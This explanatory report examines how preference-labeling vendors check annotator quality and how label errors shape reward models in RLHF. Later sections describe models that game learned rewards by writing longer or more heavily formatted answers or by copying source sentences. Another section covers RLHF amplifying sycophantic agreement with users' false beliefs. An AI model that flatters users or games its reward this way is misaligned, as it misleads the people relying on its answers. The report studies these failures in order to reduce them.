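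A reward model is trained on people's preferences, so its confidence may be highest when the better answer is also longer and neatly formatted. The comparisons with the highest confidence could therefore be a poor test of whether annotators follow the guidelines rather than surface cues.

The earlier estimates put Wu and Aji's experts at 87% accuracy when the correct answer was longer and 69% when it was shorter. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 16, someone with those accuracies would pass 89% of the time if the longer answer was always correct, but only 21% of the time if the shorter one was. Developers should therefore score the two kinds of item separately. The people who wrote the guidelines should also confirm that the text determines the correct answer to each item, because a reward model's certainty can't show that.

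### Overlapping labels, hidden repeats and catch items

The simplest check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer is to give the same comparison to several people. In the 2019 project, 5% of the queries each went to five different annotators. Comparing their answers can identify someone who labels at random, but it will also flag an annotator who correctly applies a rule that everyone else has misread.

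Another option is to repeat comparisons to measure self-consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares these hidden repeats with checks by an expert. If η is the annotator's commitment, the share of comparisons judged carefully and not at random, the agreement rates in its model are:

- agreement with the expert = (1 + cη)/2
- agreement with the annotator's own earlier label = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

Here c measures how strongly the expert and a careful annotator tend to favor the same answer, averaged over all comparisons. δ is how often a careful annotator in effect guesses when a comparison is repeated. If the expert and the annotator would each choose a given answer with probability p, then c = 4(p − 0.5)². When comparisons are close, p is near 0.5 and c is near zero, so even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only about half the time.

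The table applies the model to an annotator who is careful on every comparison and one who is careful on 80% of them. The last column shows how many checked items the developer needs to flag the second annotator 80% of the time while wrongly flagging the first only 5% of the time. (The values of p and δ are invented.)

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Items needed |
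|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, many close comparisons (p = 0.80) | 68.0% | 64.4% | About 1,060 |
| Expert, mostly clear comparisons (p = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 100 |
| Hidden repeats (δ = 0.1) | 95.0% | 86.0% | About 50 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* estimated how many items an expert check would need on four real datasets, using preference models as stand-ins for human choices. On three of them, even the best possible check needed 100 to 500 items to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, where preferences were much clearer, needed far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them would take so much expert time that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labeling. The paper therefore recommends hidden repeats.

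That advice is better suited to projects that collect annotators' own opinions than to projects with written rules. The middle row shows that expert checks become much cheaper when most comparisons have a clear answer, which good guidelines are supposed to ensure. Hidden repeats also work only if careless labels are random, so they miss annotators who follow a consistent shortcut or remember their earlier guesses.

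Researchers have used several of these checks in recent studies of other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated pairs of chatbot answers for similarity, first overall and then separately in meaning and form. Each person rated three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the sides swapped. They gave the same score in 53 of 72 repeated ratings, and the other 19 differed by no more than one point on the five-point scale.

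Each person also received two catch items, which were pairs of identical answers. The annotators gave them the highest possible similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. Their agreement on ordinary pairs was modest, at 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning on a chance-corrected scale. Passing the catch items therefore showed that people were looking at the answers, but not that they shared a standard. In preference labeling, the correct label for a catch item could be a tie. If ties aren't allowed, catch items could reveal whether someone habitually picks one side.

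Qiu and colleagues also planted a surface cue by giving both answers the same kinds of formatting in three pairs with little similarity in meaning. These pairs had average overall similarity scores of 2.13, 2.50 and 2.63, compared with 2.13 for ordinary pairs with similarly low automatic similarity scores. The matching format may have raised two of the scores, but three pairs are too few to be sure. A preference project could similarly add headings and lists to the wrong answer in a gold item.

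In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists compare pairs of Chinese paintings and repeated 30 pairs for each specialist. Individual specialists made the same choice between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. The researchers also checked whether a specialist who preferred one painting to a second, and the second to a third, preferred the first to the third. The specialists broke this rule in 0.10% to 4.47% of possible cases, whereas someone choosing at random without ties would break it in 25%.

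When a project compares several answers to the same prompt, this check can use labels the developer has already collected. But like hidden repeats, it can miss an annotator who ignores the guidelines and ranks answers by length, because those rankings are perfectly consistent.

### Written reasons and reviewers

A written justification can show whether an annotator read the answers and applied the right rule. Reviewers can also check it for signs of chatbot use, but it takes time to write.

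Annotators can also edit the answer they prefer. Liu and colleagues say Meta's Llama 3 project provided this option. An edit shows what the annotator thought was still wrong with the better answer. For example, a reviewer can see that someone improved the formatting but left an obvious factual error in place, which the label alone would not show.

On the book project, a second annotator often gave detailed feedback on completed tasks, and the first could respond. Wu and colleagues don't report how much this improved the labels, but letting the first annotator respond is sensible because reviewers also make mistakes. A dispute can also reveal a gap in the guidelines.

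How much a reviewer improves the labels depends on how independent the review is. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes but wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels. The final labels are then right 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88% of the time. If seeing the original label leads the reviewer to correct only 30% of the mistakes, accuracy falls to 82%. A reviewer who labels the comparison before seeing the annotator's choice avoids this anchoring, but the review then takes about as long as the original work.

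Reviewers also can't correct a problem that the guidelines tell everyone to ignore. The book project summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries. At the higher levels, annotators judged a summary only against the shorter summaries it was based on, not against the book. If a shorter summary contained an error, a summary that repeated it counted as accurate under the guidelines. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that letting annotators consult the original text might have helped with such errors, but it would also have made the task harder.

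*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that people working with language models and tools produced better preference data than people working alone, particularly on objective tasks. It also found that different models had strong biases of their own, and that many comparisons were hard even for trained annotators. A model can therefore help a reviewer check a date or run some code, but its overall verdict isn't a reliable standard for judging the annotator.

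### Time tracking

A minimum time stops annotators from clicking through without looking. In the painting study, annotators had to spend at least ten seconds on each pair and on the guidelines page. They typically spent 21 to 28 seconds per pair, so the minimum probably affected few choices. Ten seconds is also too short to read detailed guidelines, so a timer on that page shows only that they opened the page.

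The minimum labeling time for chatbot answers needs to depend on their length. A label entered after 30 seconds is suspicious if the annotator had to compare two 500-word answers. An annotator who takes ten minutes may have checked the answers carefully or may have been doing something else.

As the worker accounts showed, some vendors also track time to find or penalize people who are too slow. Time tracking can therefore support adherence to the guidelines when it flags labels made too quickly, or undermine it when it flags labels that took too long.

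### Removal, bonuses and annotators who adapt

Annotators can adjust how hard they work once they know how the vendor tests them, but the pass-mark calculations assume that their accuracy is fixed. Liu and several of the same collaborators studied this behavior in both of their 2025 papers, using a principal-agent model. In the model, a company offers a payment scheme, and the annotator decides how carefully to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company sees only the results on n checked items.

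Suppose the company pays a bonus for passing a gold test. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, an annotator who eases off from 90% to 85% accuracy lowers their chance of a bonus from 96% to 83%. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, the same change lowers it only from 99.9% to 93%. The longer test is better at identifying weak annotators, but it gives a good one less reason to stay well above the pass mark. The company can raise the pass mark, but careful annotators will then fail more often through bad luck.

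This is why checking more items helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If effort were fixed, the chance that a good annotator fails would fall exponentially as the test got longer. When effort can vary continuously, annotators drift towards the pass mark, where luck still matters. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how far the company's benefit falls short of what it would get if it could observe quality directly:

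- with a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n)
- with pay that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n

Going from 20 checked items to 100 would therefore cut the shortfall by a factor of about 2.8 with a bonus and 5 with steadily rising pay. These figures are rough because the formulas describe large n. The formulas also leave out constants, so they don't determine which scheme is better for a particular project. But no other payment scheme shrinks the shortfall faster than steadily rising pay. More informative checks reduce the shortfall under both schemes.

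Liu and colleagues extend the result for bonuses to a broader class of tests based on gold items. They find that the uncertainty about whether the annotator gets the bonus also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In the model, people dislike risk, so the company has to pay more to make an unpredictable bonus attractive.

The models also assume that the company knows how much annotators dislike extra effort and that annotators understand the scheme well enough to respond to it. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, especially when workers say they don't know how vendors judge them. The Prolific experiment compared types of gold items, not payment schemes, so it doesn't test the models' predictions.

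The same reasoning applies to removing annotators who score below a cutoff, since keeping the job works like a bonus. Annotators who know the cutoff may do just enough to stay above it. If the vendor keeps it secret, annotators may work more carefully to be safe, though unclear standards can also push them to work faster.

Vendors can also remove the wrong annotators when they judge them by agreement with the group. An annotator who often disagrees may have a defensible reading of the criteria, or may be the only one who read them properly, so reviewing these annotators is better than removing them automatically. Zhao and colleagues flagged the specialists whose rankings differed most from the group's, reviewed them, and kept them all.

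### Vendors' claims and outside checks

Vendors' public statements mostly describe their rules. Mercor, for example, bans the use of language models but hasn't published the share of its labels that follow its clients' guidelines. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target, but the target doesn't show how many people met it or whether the reviewers' answers were right.

The 2019 OpenAI project is one of the few published cases in which someone other than the vendor checked the vendor's filter. After Scale had done its quality control, the researchers compared their own labels with the annotators'. Agreement was low, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the data contained a significant amount of signal but were worse than the researchers' own labels. Scale had adapted its usual methods for a subjective task with a fast turnaround, so this result shouldn't be taken as a measure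 of the company's work today.

The check was independent of the vendor, Scale, but not of the project, because the researchers were Scale's clients and had written the instructions. The book project's account of its quality control also comes from the people who ran the project. There appears to be no public audit of a preference vendor's labels by anyone without a stake in the project.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, customers don't see how many extra answers and discarded labels it takes to find good annotators. A client can still audit the labels as they did, by labeling a random sample without looking at the annotators' choices. Their sample of 100 queries gave a margin of about 5 percentage points, and halving that margin would take about 400 queries.

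## What unfaithful labels do to the trained model

If an audit finds that 15% of the labels are wrong, the effect on the trained model depends on both that rate and whether the errors point in the same direction. Random errors mostly weaken what the model learns, but errors that many annotators share can teach it the opposite of what the guidelines call for.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A with probability P, and a share e of their labels then flips at random. A vote for A is either a choice of A that didn't flip, with probability (1 − e)P, or a choice of B that did, with probability e(1 − P). Adding the two gives:

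observed preference for A = e + (1 − 2e) × P

If P is 80% and a fifth of the labels flip, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75, but A still leads, as it will for any flip rate e below one half. The noise mainly means that a developer needs more labels to see the same preference equally clearly. The number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about three when 20% of labels flip and 25 when 40% do.

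When more than half the labels are flipped, training pushes the model in the opposite direction. Ziegler and colleagues saw the extreme case in 2019, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward on their sentiment task, which has the same effect as flipping every label. Their instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

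A shared error can reverse the direction of a preference with far fewer wrong labels than random errors would need. Suppose a share s of annotators always chooses B because it is longer, and the rest judge carefully and choose A with probability P. The observed preference for A is then (1 − s) × P. If P is 60% and s is 20%, A gets 48% and B leads, although the shortcut changed only 12% of the labels. Random flips in 20% of the labels would have left A ahead with 56%.

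Collecting more labels helps only if annotators are right more than half the time. The table shows how often the majority is correct when they vote independently.

| Votes per comparison | Each annotator is right 60% of the time | Each annotator is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 99 | 98% | 16% |

A reward model similarly pools labels across many comparisons of the same kind, so more data can increase its confidence in a mistake that annotators share. An accuracy of 45% is plausible for some kinds of comparison, since by the earlier estimate, Wu and Aji's crowdworkers were right only 42% of the time when the shorter answer was correct.

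An average error rate can hide a group of comparisons that annotators mislabel more often than not. If the shorter answer is correct in a fifth of the comparisons, and annotators mislabel 55% of those but only 5% of the ones where the longer answer is correct, the overall error rate is 15%. A reward model that can tell the two kinds apart will still learn the wrong answer for that fifth. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) both assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on the item, which is more realistic than a uniform rate.

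### Experiments that add errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how the trained model changes as the error rate rises. They treated a large reward model's ratings of paired summaries and chatbot answers as the correct labels, corrupted between 5% and 50% of those labels, and trained a small language model on the result. They then counted how often the reward model rated the trained model's text above the original model's.

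Below an error rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat when 45% of the labels were wrong, and hurt only when the labels were completely random. This roughly matches the formula, in which the number of labels needed rises steeply as e approaches one half.

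Reward models seem to tolerate noise even better. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), their performance held up until 30–40% of the labels had been reversed, although their predictions moved closer to 50/50. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern when some labels are replaced with random ones. Average accuracy on a standard test was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomized and 72% with three quarters. Accuracy fell more on the hardest chat comparisons, from 68% to 55%, which is not far above chance. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing three quarters of the labels is closer to reversing 37.5% of them than 75%.

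Gao and colleagues also tried errors that were more common on close pairs, and errors from a noisy copy of the reward model. At the same error rate, all three kinds did similar damage, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. The experiment didn't include errors that consistently favor a feature such as length, the sort that reverses a preference, so it doesn't support that conclusion for surface cues. The trained models were also small by current standards, at 770 million parameters.

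### The summarizer that learned to copy

A shared shortcut may have affected the trained model in OpenAI's 2019 summarization project. The instructions for Reddit posts said that a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and that a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions for news articles were similar, and neither set mentioned copying.

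After training on 60,000 labels, Ziegler and colleagues' model became what they called a "smart copier". It mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings such as greetings.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries from the original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from the trained model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
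| Annotators preferred the trained model to a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Annotators preferred the trained model to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

(The researchers judged accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.)

One explanation is that the annotators followed their instructions. The original model sometimes copied sentences from the source, which are usually accurate, and the labels reinforced this copying. Another version of the model, first trained on human-written summaries, copied much less, but its summaries were accurate for only 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles. When the instructions penalize invented information, annotators are often right to prefer the model that copies to this version.

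But annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary, by 97% to 3% for Reddit posts and 89% to 11% for news articles. The opening of a Reddit post rarely contains all its important points. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators were evaluating something other than the quality the model was supposed to learn. They suspected that the annotators were using the shortcut described earlier, a quick check for copying.

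The shortcut is inferred from the results, since nobody watched the annotators work. Truncation could also explain part of the preference. The researchers cut long texts to 500 tokens, so a human-written summary may mention something from the missing part. If annotators saw only the shortened text, the instructions required them to mark that summary down. But this seems unlikely to explain a margin as large as 97% to 3%.

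The researchers also warned that it was "perilous" to have the same pool of annotators train and evaluate a model. Here the annotators greatly preferred the trained model to the original, so their preferences alone would have suggested that the project had succeeded.

### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of preference training they could reproduce without preferences. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's answers on 500 test prompts.

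| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length reward | Win rate of the longest of eight ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Paid annotators | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | User votes | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward with no information about quality therefore did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences between the two methods mean little.

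The simulated judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than the usual answer, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving far from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

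The WebGPT results are the most relevant because only they involve paid annotators working under written guidelines. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the annotators' comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and training a model to raise those scores increased its average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

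Singhal and colleagues trace this to which patterns were easy for the reward model to learn. It made no confident prediction on most of its training comparisons, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly tracked length. WebGPT's guidelines put unsupported claims first, but a reward model can't easily detect whether a source supports a claim. Even if the annotators followed those guidelines well, the reward model could still have learned mostly about length, so the labels are only one possible cause when a trained model writes too much.

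### How training enlarges a small bias

The next step of training can exaggerate whatever the reward model favors. In the ideal case, training changes how often a model writes one kind of answer instead of another according to this formula:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / k)

Here k is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a condition shared by many annotators that shifts a preference from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this shift exactly will score the favored kind of answer ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points, higher than the other. If the original model writes both kinds equally often and k is 0.1, the trained model will write the favored kind 77% of the time. With a k of 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, it will do so 95% of the time. Real training stops short of the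 ideal, but a bias too small to notice in the labels can still become obvious in the model.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this reasoning to agreement with users' false beliefs. They show that training pushes a model towards agreement if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, at least while the training pressure is weak. If the reward model matches the annotators' preferences exactly, the direction of the push depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer agreement, which can be negative even when they prefer it more often than not. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will favor correction on average.

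To test the second half of this chain, the researchers used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers to each question. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on those 30–40% of questions and less common on the rest. The experiment didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to their labels, so the link to annotators rests on the theory and the earlier evidence from HH-RLHF.

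Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did start from the labels. They removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted answer when nothing else differed.

| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
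|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Language models trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists, and the effect was strongest when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. This setup is close to a worst case because the added pairs differed only in formatting, all favored the formatted answer, and had no other formatted answers to contradict them. Annotators' real labels are much messier, so a 1% bias in them would probably have a smaller effect.

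### Noise-tolerant training

Developers can try to repair the damage during training. If they know the flip rate, they can reverse the formula for random errors:

P = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting an observed preference of 68% for a flip rate of 20% restores the original 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that applies the same idea to the training penalty for each label. But this correction makes shared errors worse. In the earlier example, the shortcut lowered A's share from 60% to 48%. A developer who mistook the problem for 20% random flips would "correct" the 48% to (0.48 − 0.2)/0.6, or 47%, which is further from the true 60%.

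Robust methods can also do worse than the ordinary method when labels are clean. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the ordinary method did best without label noise, and the new method overtook it as noise increased.

Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for the 227 annotators in MultiPref and gave less weight to those with low estimated reliability. With this weighting, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) models annotators in more detail, estimating a separate pattern of mistakes for each person. Neither method starts from known correct labels, so if most annotators share a shortcut, the few who follow the guidelines can be given less weight.

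Filtering has the same limitation. *Users as Annotators* (2025) raised the average reward by over 10% by dropping the least attentive fifth of annotators, but it simulated the annotators and used a reward model to define what an attentive one would choose. With real people, dropping annotators with low agreement didn't improve OpenAI's 2020 reward model, and the filtering experiment on PluriHarms changed some verdicts but didn't show that they had become more faithful.

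Gao and colleagues instead kept only comparisons with a clear difference in quality. This filtering helped when errors clustered on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. The filter also relied on the reward model that had defined the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

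A targeted remedy makes more sense for a surface cue, but only if the developer knows which cue is the problem. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with lists or bold text, which removed 57% of their data and produced a worse reward model. They did better by training a reward model with separate scores for formatting and everything else, then ignoring the formatting score. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose adding pairs in which the padded or flattering answer is rejected.

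### Error rates in developers' own data

These experiments show the effect of a given error, but not how common it is in developers' private training data. For other data, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while Gao and colleagues say that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. The higher range is based partly on disagreement between crowdworkers and experts, so it may include some of the experts' mistakes.

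*RLTHF* (2025) describes a more direct test on public data. A model identified suspect labels, and the researchers reversed them, changing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summary comparisons. On HH-RLHF, models trained on the altered labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for models trained on the original labels. On the Reddit summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. The gain on HH-RLHF suggests that many of its labels were unhelpful for training, but it doesn't show that they broke the project's guidelines, which left most of the judgment to the annotators.

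A developer could improve on this test by having the people who wrote the guidelines relabel a random sample of comparisons, then training one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. Testing both models on comparisons where the guidelines favor the shorter or plainer answer would show how much the annotators' errors had changed what the model learned.
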